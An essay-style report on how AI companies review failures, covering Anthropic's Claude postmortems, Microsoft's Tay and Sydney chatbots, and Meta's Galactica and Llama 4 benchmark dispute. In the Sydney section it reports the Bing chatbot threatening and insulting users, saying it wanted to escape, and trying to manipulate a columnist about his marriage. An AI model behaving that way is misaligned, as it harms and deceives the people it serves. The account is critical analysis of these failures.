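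Google is confident that postmortems have reduced its outages, but it gives no figures. Its most concrete evidence is one case in a later chapter, also titled *Postmortem Culture*. When engineers retried a failed procedure for retiring one rack of servers, the list of machines to erase was already empty. A bug made the software treat the empty list as "no filter", so within minutes it wiped every machine of that type worldwide. A similar incident three years later did far less damage because of fixes from the first postmortem.

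### A postmortem step by step

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had got worse. The company traced the complaints to three bugs, which it explained in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). The document is a good test of how closely an AI company follows the blameless postmortem method.

Google tells teams to agree in advance on what will trigger a postmortem, such as degradation that users can see, any loss of data, or a problem that monitoring missed. Otherwise the people with the most to be embarrassed about could decide whether to hold a review. Claude's bugs would have met at least two of Google's criteria, since users noticed them and Anthropic's tests didn't. But Anthropic gave no standing rule for publishing. It said that it doesn't usually share this much technical detail and had made an exception because the problems were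 so broad and complex (quoted in Willison, 2025).

The next part of a postmortem is a timeline, and Anthropic's is thorough. On August 5, a fault began sending about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs. Two more bugs arrived on August 25 and 26, one of which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. On August 29, a routine change to how the company distributed its traffic made the first fault much worse. At its peak, during one hour on August 31, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. The first fixes went out on September 2. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's running log of the incident, shows that on September 12 the company promised a postmortem, which it published five days later.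 Google recommends publishing within about a week, while memories are fresh.

Reviewers then look for contributing causes, preferably several. The third bug illustrates this best. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing from the most likely next words, and Anthropic used a fast approximate method to find them. In December 2024, its engineers added a workaround for a fault that occasionally dropped the most likely word. In August 2025, they rewrote that code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem. But the workaround had been hiding a deeper bug, which sometimes made the approximate method return completely wrong results. This is a second story in Allspaw's sense, because removing the workaround looks careless only to someone who already knows about the deeper bug.

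Anthropic also explained why it took weeks to notice. Its evaluations weren't sensitive enough, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations where things had gone wrong. Nobody had a good way to connect a burst of complaints online with a recent change to the servers. These are faults in the organisation, so this part of the postmortem is clearly a learning response.

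Anthropic's action items are weaker. Google wants each action item to have an owner, a priority, a tracking number and an end state that someone can check. *Postmortem Action Items* (Lunney, Lueder and Beyer, 2017) gives the example of replacing "Investigate monitoring for this scenario" with an instruction to add an alert for when a service returns more than 1% errors. Anthropic had already made some specific changes, such as switching to an exact method for choosing words and adding a test for stray characters. It also promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous evaluations on live systems, and better debugging tools, but it named no owners or deadlines and didn't define "more sensitive". InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a programmer who objected that the company seemed to lack basic automated tests for the faulty code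 and was just going to rely more on evaluations.

Anthropic may well have an internal version with names and dates, but outsiders can't check. This matters because the most common shortcoming of postmortems is a lack of follow-up, according to Lunney and colleagues, who had thousands of Google's postmortems to look back on. Among the unfinished items, important ones had been open for almost as long as trivial ones.

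The last steps are review and circulation. At Google, senior engineers check the draft for gaps, and its authors then share it as widely as they can. Some offices have postmortem reading clubs, and new engineers act out old incidents as a training exercise. Anthropic made its postmortem public but didn't describe any review. It credited the author and thanked six colleagues by name, and it didn't name anyone as being at fault. An engineer at OpenAI publicly congratulated everyone who had worked on the debugging and the write-up. Anthropic's staff could see that the colleagues it named were being thanked, but whether that made anyone readier to report the next bug is unknown.

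### Anthropic's second postmortem, in April 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic published another one, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. It again described three separate causes:

- On March 4, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning that Claude did in Claude Code, because long pauses were making the program look frozen. It undid this on April 7.
- On March 26, it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it on every turn after that, so Claude kept forgetting why it was doing things. The fix came on April 10.
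- On April 16, it added a line to the system prompt telling Claude to keep its messages short, which made its code worse. It removed the line four days later.

The action items are better this time. Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, to release risky changes gradually, and to have more of its staff use the same version as customers. An outsider could conceivably check whether Anthropic did these things, though the items still have no owners or dates.

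The April failure also resembles the September one. In 2025, Anthropic promised evaluations that would catch problems like these, but in 2026 its evaluations again missed what users had noticed. Google advises teams in this position to ask whether they are finishing their action items too slowly or choosing the wrong ones. Anthropic didn't mention its earlier promises in the April post. But the 2025 bugs were in the servers and the 2026 ones were in the Claude Code product, so the promised evaluations may have worked where the company installed them.

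A careful postmortem can't undo what leaders said, or failed to say, before they understood the problem. Many users had lost patience before the explanation arrived. In mid-April, Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had told complaining users that the company lowered the default because people had said Claude was using too many tokens, the units in which it meters text. This was true but covered only one of the three causes. After the postmortem, Fortune (2026) quoted a user who accused the company of having "pretended nothing was wrong". LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) concluded that developers need information during an incident as well as a good account weeks later.

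### When there is no single faulty change

In both cases the fault was in the software around the model, as Willison (2026) pointed out about the April bugs. Anthropic's postmortems therefore cover the easier kind of failure, where an engineer can find a line of code and remove it. Gemini's images and GPT-4o's flattery came from how their companies had built or trained the system to behave, so there may be no such line to remove.

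Many machine learning failures are of the easier kind. In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood reviewed the outages of one of Google's largest and oldest machine learning systems and found that most had little to do with machine learning. McGlohon (2021) classes 30% of the outages as inherent to machine learning and 40% as inherent to running software across many computers. However, that system wasn't a chatbot, and the review didn't count offensive outputs.

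Todd Underwood, one of the two researchers, later became Anthropic's head of reliability and apologised publicly for the 2025 bugs. While still at Google, he had described almost the same situation in *Nothing to Recommend It* (2021), an account of a real outage whose cause and timeline were both unclear. In his slides, *ML Outage Fable* (2021), he adds that model quality is so hard to monitor that the public often detects an incident first.

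Chance makes this worse. Suppose a model gives an offensive answer to one prompt in 1,000, and a change to its training doubles that to two. Engineers who test the new version on 1,000 prompts should expect two offensive answers. But the old version would also produce two or more in about 26% of such tests, and the new one would produce none in about 14%, so the engineers can't tell from one test whether the change had any effect. With 100,000 prompts, they should expect about 100 offensive answers from the old version and 200 from the new one, and the difference would be obvious. But before a scandal, engineers often don't know what to test for.

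Postmortems can still be useful for model failures. The method doesn't require a single cause, and a team can replace part of the timeline with experiments. Anthropic's engineers did this in April by removing lines from the system prompt to test each one's effect. They used a broader set of evaluations than they had before the launch, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop. Doing the same for post-training would mean retraining the model without the suspected part of the training, which costs much more, so reviewers will more often have to settle for a probable cause and say that it is only probable.

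### When people disagree about what counts as an error

When a server goes down, everyone agrees that it should have stayed up. Google can therefore ask reviewers to assume that everybody meant well and did the right thing with the information they had. But if a chatbot refuses to criticise a politician, people will disagree about whether it failed.

The change of March 4 is a mild example. Anthropic's tests had shown that less reasoning made Claude slightly less intelligent and much faster, and the company chose speed. Users preferred intelligence, and Anthropic later called the choice "the wrong tradeoff". In the same post, it insisted that it never intentionally degrades its models. The model hadn't changed, and the company had announced the new setting inside the product, but a customer could reasonably reply that Anthropic had knowingly made the product a little worse. Better information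 about users might have prevented this decision, but it wouldn't settle an argument over how a chatbot should talk about immigration.

The aviation rules don't help much here either, because the FAA's waiver covers inadvertent violations, and somebody who writes an instruction about politics into a system prompt does it on purpose. The substitution test fails too, because an equally competent colleague might have written the opposite instruction without either of them being negligent. A postmortem can still record who chose the behaviour, what alternatives they considered, who objected and why the decision went ahead, as OpenAI partly did in its posts about GPT-4o's flattery. Staff would then at least know that the company had made a choice, and could argue with it.

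### When the decision came from the top

James Reason's five conditions for a successful reporting system include keeping the people who collect reports separate from those who can punish. US aviation does this by having NASA, which is independent of the FAA, collect safety reports. A company's postmortem has no such separation. At Google, vice-presidents and directors regularly review postmortems, which helps when a fix needs money or people but helps less when the cause was a vice-president's decision to launch early.

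Blameless reviews can be awkward when a senior person may be at fault, as an example in Google's own advice shows. A vice-president says in a meeting that somebody must have known the idea was bad, and asks why nobody listened to that person. An engineer is supposed to reply that everyone surely had the best intent, and to ask whether there were warning signs that "we" could have heeded. This tactful reply may well protect a junior colleague, but if the vice-president was the one who didn't listen, it also protects him. The therapists in Nembhard and Edmondson's study felt less safe speaking up than doctors did, and an engineer writing a review that her chief executive has commissioned is in a worse position than they were. She may write that "the launch process allowed too little time for testing" and leave out who set the date.

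An outside investigator could ask about the date. For this to work, the company would have to let the investigator interview staff in confidence and publish without the chief executive's approval.

### Legal exposure

A published postmortem could also help people who sue the company. American law gives air accident investigations some protection from this. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), nobody can use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in a suit for damages, because Congress wanted to keep the Board out of such disputes. The rule protects the Board's analysis but not its factual reports, which are admissible. It doesn't cover a company's analysis of its own failure, and a sentence such as "our evaluations weren't sensitive enough" could be useful to a plaintiff.

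Anthropic was unlikely to face a large lawsuit over Thai characters in an English answer. But when a chatbot may have contributed to a death, the threat of lawsuits gives the company's leaders a strong reason to say less. The aviation precedent doesn't cover such cases either, since NASA's scheme excludes accidents. An AI company that wants to copy aviation should therefore begin with its near misses, which it can discuss honestly at less risk. It could share those reviews with staff without publishing them, although a court might still order it to hand them over.

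### Does blamelessness let leaders off?

A postmortem that blames nobody also clears the executive who overruled the testers. Saying "the process failed" protects whoever designed the process, and critics can fairly suspect that companies like blamelessness for this reason.

Allspaw answers that engineers are still very much "on the hook", because they have to explain what happened and help prevent it from happening again. Code for America's *From Accident to Investment* calls this forward-looking accountability. In *Just Culture*, Dekker similarly distinguishes between asking which rule someone broke and what penalty they deserve, and treating accountability as giving an account and repairing the harm. Just culture still allows punishment for recklessness, and Reason's definition doesn't exempt executives.

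This is a good answer for engineers, who have a boss to give their account to, but it is less convincing for a chief executive, who may have nobody inside the company asking for one. In practice, attention tends to fall on people lower in the hierarchy. Dekker complained in an interview with AHRQ, the US government's healthcare research agency, that Americans typically treat just culture as a way of holding employees accountable. The European definition, reproduced by the aviation safety library SKYbrary, protects "front-line operators and others", so it is mainly about people with little power.

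A board could apply the substitution test to its chief executive by asking whether another competent person, given the same warnings, would have launched. A leader can protect staff from blame without claiming the same protection for himself. He can say "I decided to launch, and these were the warnings I had" without naming anyone else. The engineers who warned him would then have some reason to warn him again.

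## What did Microsoft's leaders do after Tay and Sydney?

Two of Microsoft's chatbots turned abusive in public, Tay in 2016 and Bing's chatbot in 2023. Between the two failures, Microsoft's leaders often said they had learned from Tay, and the second failure is some evidence of what they had learned.

### Tay and Peter Lee's apology

Microsoft's research arm and its Bing search team released Tay on Twitter on March 23, 2016. The chatbot imitated a young American woman, and Microsoft expected it to get better at conversation by learning from users. Shepherd recounts in *Tay scandal taught us to take accountability, says Microsoft CEO* that trolls instead taught it racial slurs and conspiracy theories. Microsoft took Tay down in less than 24 hours.

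The company's explanation got better over the next two days. In an early statement, Microsoft said of Tay only that "some of its responses are inappropriate" and that the company was making adjustments. On Thursday, a spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. On Friday, Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, published an apology, "Learning from Tay's introduction". He still described a coordinated attack, but wrote that Microsoft had made "a critical oversight" and added, "We take full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time" (quoted in Durusau, 2016).

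Lee's account included something Microsoft should have done differently as well as what the attackers did, so this was more of a learning response than a blaming one. He also said that Tay would return only when the company could better anticipate malicious users. Five days later, Microsoft accidentally put it back on Twitter while testing it, and it began tweeting about drugs, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. The accident suggests that Microsoft didn't yet have good control over its own tests, though it doesn't make the apology insincere.

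### How leaders retold the story of Tay

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, continued to use Tay as a lesson. At the London launch of his book *Hit Refresh*, he said that the episode had influenced the company's design principles and that "we have to take accountability". He said that, above all, Microsoft needed to be able to foresee attacks like the one on Tay.

In a podcast interview in February 2023, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, called Tay "one of the catalyzing events" for the company's work on AI safety and ethics (quoted in Mollman, 2023, *Microsoft is upstaging Google in A.I. now*). He said the lesson had been to get serious about doing such things responsibly, not to avoid ever doing them again. He also claimed that the principles Microsoft had adopted since Tay made its staff readier to accept OpenAI's technology. They resisted it less than one might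 imagine, he said, because they knew "what muscle they were going to go exercise".

Some of this is easy to confirm. After Tay, Microsoft adopted a set of AI principles, created an Office of Responsible AI to turn them into rules, and built an ethics and society team that had about 30 people by 2020. It's unclear how much of this happened because of Tay, since Microsoft had other reasons to want rules for AI, including its large investments in the technology. Scott was also speaking in the week that Microsoft relaunched Bing with an OpenAI model, when he had good reason to reassure people that the company had changed.

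Lee, Nadella and Scott were all executives, and their accounts don't include the views of anyone who worked on Tay. Scott's remark about resistance is a boss's claim about what his employees thought. Even if he was right that few people objected, the rest may have trusted the safeguards or thought that objecting was pointless.

### Sydney

Microsoft announced the new Bing on February 7, 2023, and opened it to a limited group of testers. Within days, its chatbot was threatening and insulting some of them. It compared Matt O'Brien, an Associated Press reporter, to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, according to NPR's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’*. During a conversation of more than two hours, it told Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, that its real name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it loved him. It also tried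 to persuade him that he was unhappily married.

A little over a week after the launch, Microsoft published its first assessment in *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post subtitled "Learning from our first week". The post begins with good news, including that 71% of users had given the AI-powered answers a thumbs up. But ratings of search answers are little evidence of how a chatbot behaves two hours into an argument. Further down, the post acknowledges that in chats of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that weren't "in line with our designed tone".

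Microsoft said that long chats could confuse Sydney's model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. The second explanation is plausible because a language model writes each reply as a continuation of the conversation so far, and a hostile reply fits a chat that has already turned hostile. Microsoft also wrote that getting such replies took a lot of prompting, "so most of you won't run into it".

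Scott spoke to Roose at about the same time. In *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, Roose reports that Scott called Roose's chat with Bing "part of the learning process" and was glad it had happened in public, because such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab". Microsoft's blog post made the same point, and Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice-president, told Axios that month, "You can’t build the perfect product in a lab" (quoted in NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*).

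Microsoft then limited each conversation to five turns. This was a sensible fix if long chats were the problem, since starting a new chat clears away the text the model has been imitating. Bing also began to decline questions about its feelings or about Sydney. Microsoft soon started to raise the turn limit.

### The complaints from India

Scott's remark looked worse after people found out that Microsoft had been testing a chatbot called Sydney in India. On November 23, 2022, almost eleven weeks before the launch, a user named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney was misbehaving. When Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot allegedly answered, "You are alone and powerless. You are irrelevant and doomed." Mollman (2023) notes in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* that Fortune couldn't confirm the replies were authentic, though they resembled those Roose and others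 later received.

Another user besides Gupta complained, writing that Microsoft should either remove the bot or fix it completely, according to Semafor. The customer service representative who answered on the forum didn't seem to know what Sydney was and asked whether this was "a Bing issue". Ben Schmidt, an outsider from the mapping company Nomic, reportedly drew attention to the thread in February.

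Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of advertising and web services, tweeted that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later conceded that the team seemed to have overlooked a few complaints. Yet The Star's *Microsoft was tuning AI months before disturbing responses arose* reports that the company had spent months adjusting its models to fix aggressive replies dating back to November. Both accounts could be true if the engineers adjusting the models knew about the replies but Parakhin, who was speaking for the product, didn't.

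The complaints from India don't strictly contradict Scott. He argued that a company needs ordinary users outside the lab to find this sort of fault, and Gupta was one. But such users had already found the fault, and Microsoft lacked a reliable way to get their complaints to whoever was deciding when to launch.

The problem also seems like one a lab could have found. By Microsoft's own account, the trouble began after about 15 questions, which an employee could ask in an afternoon. After Tay, testers might have thought to include rude questions. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said that researchers, policy experts and engineers had studied the technology's potential harms before the launch, so the company did make a serious effort, but it may have prepared mostly for the wrong danger. Nadella's lesson from Tay was about foreseeing attacks, whereas the new chatbot could become hostile to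 someone who had simply kept talking to it.

Forum posts are easy to miss, and Semafor thought Microsoft's executives could be forgiven for not reading a few of them. It still thought they should have known that chatbots misbehave when people provoke them. But a couple of reports may be a sign of many more problems that nobody reported, as with the drug errors in the hospitals Edmondson studied.

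In addition to the warnings from the forum, OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of putting its unreleased model into Bing, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, which relies on a *Wall Street Journal* report.

### Learning about the chatbot but not about the launch

Microsoft's reaction to Sydney was a learning response, at least regarding the chatbot itself. The company named a cause within days and made a change that addressed it. Scott also took bad news well. He said Roose's conversation was the sort people needed to have, rather than complaining that Roose had spent two hours trying to provoke the chatbot. An engineer with an awkward test result might have found that encouraging.

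Microsoft's response played down any fault in the decision to launch. If such behaviour was impossible to find in advance, nobody had tested too little or released the product too early, and the launch process didn't need fixing. Lee had admitted an oversight after Tay, but there was no such admission in the blog post or in Scott's remark to Roose. Microsoft also didn't explain publicly how the complaints from India had been missed. When Fortune asked about Gupta's exchange, the company didn't comment on it and pointed to another blog post, about long chats confusing the model. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* concluded that Microsoft had been either ignorant of its chatbot's behaviour or negligent in releasing it.

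Scott's position has some merit. Microsoft had released the new Bing to a limited group to find faults, and the ones they found seem to have upset people more than they injured anyone. A gradual release can let a company learn about faults with little harm. But it works only if someone collects what the early users find before the release expands to a larger group, and Microsoft didn't do this well enough in its India test.

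### The end of the ethics and society team

On March 6, 2023, less than three weeks after Scott spoke to Roose, Microsoft eliminated its ethics and society team. The team helped designers apply the company's AI principles to products, and had recently been looking for risks in Microsoft's use of OpenAI's technology. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* has the best evidence from Microsoft's staff in this period, because its reporters spoke to current and former employees and obtained audio of an internal meeting.

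That meeting followed an October 2022 reorganisation that had cut the team to about seven people. John Montgomery, a corporate vice-president, told them that the pressure from Scott and Nadella to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly was "very very high". One employee asked him to "please reconsider this decision", saying that the team was worried about the company's negative effects on society and that these were significant. "Can I reconsider? I don't think I will," Montgomery replied. He promised that the team was "evolving" rather than going away, with more of the work moving into product teams. About five months later, he called the remaining members to a video meeting, where they learned that the team was being disbanded.

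This closely resembles the situation Schein described, in which colleagues watch what happens when someone challenges a leader. Montgomery was polite, and there is no sign that he punished the employee for speaking. But the objection changed nothing, and his reassurance turned out to be wrong. People in that meeting could reasonably have concluded that objecting was safe but useless. Some of them came close to saying this when they told Platformer that, as Microsoft concentrated on releasing AI tools faster than its rivals, its leaders lost interest in the long-term thinking the team specialised in. One employee said that closing the team had "exposed the business to risk and human beings to risk".

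An earlier disagreement gives some idea of why they felt this way. In 2022, the team warned in a memo that Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions, could nearly copy an artist's style from little more than the artist's name. The team suggested blocking the names of living artists. Employees say Microsoft released the tool in test countries without doing this, while Microsoft says it modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns.

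Microsoft had a reasonable case for the closure. It was laying off 10,000 people across the company, and it kept the Office of Responsible AI. It also said it had spent six years adding responsible AI staff, both in that office and in its product teams. Ethics specialists inside a product team may well have more influence than a central group that arrives with objections. A former member of the ethics team disagreed, recalling that product staff would read the office's principles and say they didn't know how to apply them.

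Microsoft had made most of the cuts four months before Sydney became news, so the closure can't be treated as a reaction to the chatbot. Platformer's sources had lost their jobs or their colleagues, and their views may not have been typical. Still, the team's experience was very different from Scott's account on the podcast. He said that Tay had made Microsoft serious about ethics, but a vice-president had told the team that Scott and Nadella wanted speed. Schein's theory predicts that staff will judge their leaders' priorities by the budget rather than by statements like Scott's.

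### What OpenAI's employees saw

OpenAI, which supplied the model, had a joint deployment safety board with Microsoft to review new models for major risks before release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said Microsoft had tested an early GPT-4 in Bing in India without the board's approval (Roose, 2024). He said the board learned of the test from a series of reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

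More than a year after Sydney, Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied this and said that the Indian tests hadn't used any OpenAI model. He reversed himself after the article came out, saying that "after more research" the company had found that Bing did run a small test that included results from an early version of GPT-4. He said the board hadn't reviewed the test beforehand but approved it later.

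Some OpenAI staff thought the episode mattered. Jacob Hilton, a researcher there at the time, described it as "kind of completely ignored", according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. Rosie Campbell, another former employee, brought it up when she testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in 2026. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that she didn't consider the model itself a huge risk, but thought the companies needed to set strong precedents while the stakes were low, so that people would follow the safety process once the technology became more powerful.

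## What did Meta's leaders do after Galactica and Llama 4?

Three months before Sydney became news, Meta withdrew a language model called Galactica after a public outcry. Yann LeCun, the company's chief AI scientist, defended the model and scolded the people who had found its faults. When the Llama 4 models disappointed users in April 2025, Meta's leaders again defended their models in public, but this time they reportedly blamed the team that had built them.

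### Galactica's three days online

Papers with Code, a small group that Meta had bought in 2019, trained Galactica on data that included 48 million scientific papers. According to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica, the doomed model*, Meta advertised that the model could summarise research, solve maths problems and annotate molecules and proteins. When the demo went online in November 2022, LeCun tweeted that it "will generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything".

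Scientists who tried it found that much of this was invented. Snoswell and Burgess (2022), in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, called the output "alarmingly plausible nonsense". Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, worried that people would use it to produce authoritative-looking papers that were wrong. Readers often take the style of a journal article as a rough sign that somebody has checked the contents, but Galactica could imitate that style in text nobody had checked.

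Other critics were offended that Galactica produced nothing on some topics. The team had blocked some words to prevent offensive text, and searches for "queer theory", "racism" and "AIDS" returned nothing, according to Vice's *Facebook pulls its new AI for science because it's broken and terrible*.

Meta took the demo down on November 17, within three days of its launch.

### Why did the demo come down?

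*Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) quotes Meta's official statement on Galactica, in which Papers with Code thanked people for their feedback, said it had "paused the demo for now" and offered the models to researchers who wanted to study them. The statement didn't say what Meta's leaders did.

LeCun was blunter, tweeting, "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?" He also linked approvingly to someone who had told Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI, that perhaps Meta had removed the demo because "people like you" abused it. The blog post *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism* (2022) quotes both. LeCun blamed users and did not say Meta should have done anything differently.

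The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022) reports a better argument from LeCun, who called Galactica a demo and compared it to a driving assistant, which helps a driver without replacing him. But a fake reference is harder to notice than a car drifting out of its lane, which a driver can usually see, because the reader has to look the reference up. LeCun had also promised relevant references in his launch tweet.

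A year later, Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president for AI research, told VentureBeat that the company had withdrawn the Galactica demo so that people wouldn't be misled into using it. She said Meta had "probably misjudged" what people would expect and should have published a guide to responsible use. This was closer to learning from the failure. But she also described the launch as "low-key" and said people had wrongly treated a research project as a product. She didn't mention that Meta's own chief scientist had told people Galactica would write their papers.

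Ross Taylor, who led the research, has hinted at another explanation. He told the AI researcher Nathan Lambert that he wasn't sure he was allowed to discuss why the demo came down, but that the true reasons would astonish people (Lambert, in *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*). His remark is hard to interpret, but it means Pineau's account may be incomplete.

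### What the people who built Galactica concluded

Taylor's recollections are unusually good evidence from staff because he is named, he was there, and he criticises both himself and the public. In a retrospective quoted by Willison (2023), he wrote that the team that built Galactica had eight people, about a tenth the size of other language model teams. He said they had anticipated the criticisms, but they were overworked, lost sight of them and "lost situational awareness". They released a base model (one with no post-training) "without checks".

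The team had put four warnings about false output on the demo and assumed people would take it in good faith. The team wanted to see what scientists would ask and use those questions in later training. Taylor called this a "free goal" for journalists, who asked about other things, and said "we should have known better".

In his interview with Lambert, Taylor gave a more specific cause for the bad references. A language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text, and a setting called temperature controls how often it chooses an unlikely one. The team set the temperature to 0.7 for the demo because this made the prose better, although it made the citations less accurate. As a simplified example, if the model gave the right paper a probability of 70% and a wrong one 30%, it would always cite the right paper at a temperature near zero, but would cite the wrong one about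 23% of the time at 0.7. Taylor thought the model's citations were good and the demo had made them look worse.

But he didn't think a better model would have saved the launch. The team knew the public might not be ready, especially for something from Meta, but it was competing with a much larger group at OpenAI and wanted to be first. He said they probably took far more risk than they should have. He also thought the criticism was overblown, and called the experience "traumatizing".

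Taylor accepted much more responsibility than LeCun had. But his retrospective came a year after the launch, so it doesn't show whether Meta held a frank review at the time.

### Did Galactica make Meta more careful with LLaMA?

Meta announced its next big language model, LLaMA, in February 2023, and researchers had to fill in a form to get it. When someone asked why, LeCun answered at the time that after Meta last made a language model available to everyone, people "threw vitriol at our face" and said it would destroy the fabric of society. Pineau later said that Meta had applied the lessons of Galactica to its next models. Since two senior people connected the episodes, Galactica probably did make Meta more cautious.

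The caution was narrow and didn't last long. Somebody leaked LLaMA's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, within about a week of its release. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 for commercial use. Meta had also been wary before Galactica. Taylor said its leaders had stopped Papers with Code from hosting other people's models, partly because they feared legal trouble.

LeCun's answer also suggests that he had learned more about handling critics than about making models accurate. An access form limits who can complain, but it doesn't make the output more accurate. OpenAI's ChatGPT, which came out two weeks after Galactica's demo closed, also made things up. OpenAI had said so in its announcement, and the product was a huge success. People at Meta could have concluded from this that they should describe a model's faults more prominently, or that the public had been unfair to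 Meta.

### The dispute over Llama 4's scores

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on a Saturday in April 2025. It had reportedly delayed them several times because they fell short of its expectations. Maverick immediately ranked second on LMArena, a site where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Researchers then noticed in the small print that Meta had entered an "experimental chat version", tuned for conversation, which the public couldn't download, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025).

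A company that picks a different version of its model for each test can advertise a combination of scores that no single version has. Suppose one version scores 90 in conversation and 60 in programming, and another scores 60 and 90. The company can publish a score of 90 for both tests, although each version averages 75.

LMArena said Meta should have made the customisation clearer. LMArena also changed its rules, though Meta hadn't explicitly broken the old ones. Ashley Gabriel, a Meta spokesperson, said the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and had now released its open version for developers to adapt.

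A more serious accusation came from an anonymous post on a Chinese-language forum. The writer claimed to work on Meta's models and alleged that its leaders had suggested mixing test questions into the training data, which would inflate the models' scores. The writer also claimed to have resigned over this and to have heard that Meta's vice-president for AI had done the same, according to Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*. Nobody has verified the post. If it meant Pineau, who had announced her departure the week before, the rumour fits badly with her warm thanks to her managers and her promotion of the Llama 4 launch, both noted in VentureBeat's *Meta defends Llama 4 release against reports of mixed quality, blames bugs*.

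Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran Meta's generative AI group, replied that the claim about test questions was "simply not true and we would never do that". He attributed the uneven quality to outside services that hadn't yet set the models up properly. This may well have been part of the problem, since Lambert found the released Maverick "quite smart" on some services. But Al-Dahle didn't address the leaderboard in his post, and there the facts were against Meta.

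Later that month, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, discussed the leaderboard on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in an episode titled *Mark Zuckerberg*. Patel pointed out that Maverick now ranked 35th. Zuckerberg said he was "pretty happy" with the first Llama 4 models and that many benchmarks were easy to game. He said his team had found it "relatively easy" to tune a version that could get near the top, and that the released version had no such tuning. He added that chasing such rankings had led Meta astray before, so it would focus on what its own users valued. His view of benchmarks is sensible, but his response minimised the problem, because Meta had no good reason to advertise its LMArena ranking if the ranking meant so little.

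### What happened to the team

In private, Zuckerberg was upset, according to two people cited in *In pursuit of godlike technology, Mark Zuckerberg amps up the AI race*, a *New York Times* report that appeared in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald. They said that nobody had briefed him on the customised tests. The report says he sidelined Al-Dahle in May. Nusca (2025), in *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that senior executives blamed the Llama 4 team for the lack of progress on Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model.

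LeCun later confirmed much of this on the record. As he left to found his own company, he told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he also said that Zuckerberg "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved in this" and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. LeCun said many people had left and he expected more to go.

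LeCun had reasons to be harsh. He reported to Alexandr Wang, a 28-year-old whom he considered inexperienced, and he thought language models were a dead end. He also said he'd had almost no involvement with them since the first Llama, so he may have learned some of this second-hand. But he had little to gain from protecting Meta, and in The Decoder's account he didn't repeat the allegation about training on test questions.

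Meta described the changes differently. Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025) reports on a May 27 memo in which Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer, announced that the AI group would be split in two to give each part "more ownership". Meta cut no jobs. Al-Dahle would co-lead the part responsible for Llama, a smaller role than running the entire group. Some months later he was leading no team, according to Neowin's *Mark Zuckerberg's AI dream team seems to be falling apart*.

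The benchmark dispute also can't explain everything that followed. In June, Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in Wang's company, Scale AI, and put him in charge of a new superintelligence lab. But Zuckerberg had begun emailing outside researchers months before Llama 4 came out, after the Chinese company DeepSeek overtook Meta's models. He might have replaced the team's leaders even if they had reported every score honestly.

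### What would a researcher learn about reporting weak results?

Taylor went on to work on Llama and lead the company's reasoning team, so someone on the Galactica team could have concluded that an embarrassing failure wouldn't ruin a career at Meta. In Schein's theory, this should have influenced colleagues more than LeCun's tweets. The tweets may still have done some harm, because it's awkward for a junior researcher to say that critics have a point when the chief scientist has just accused those critics of misusing the model.

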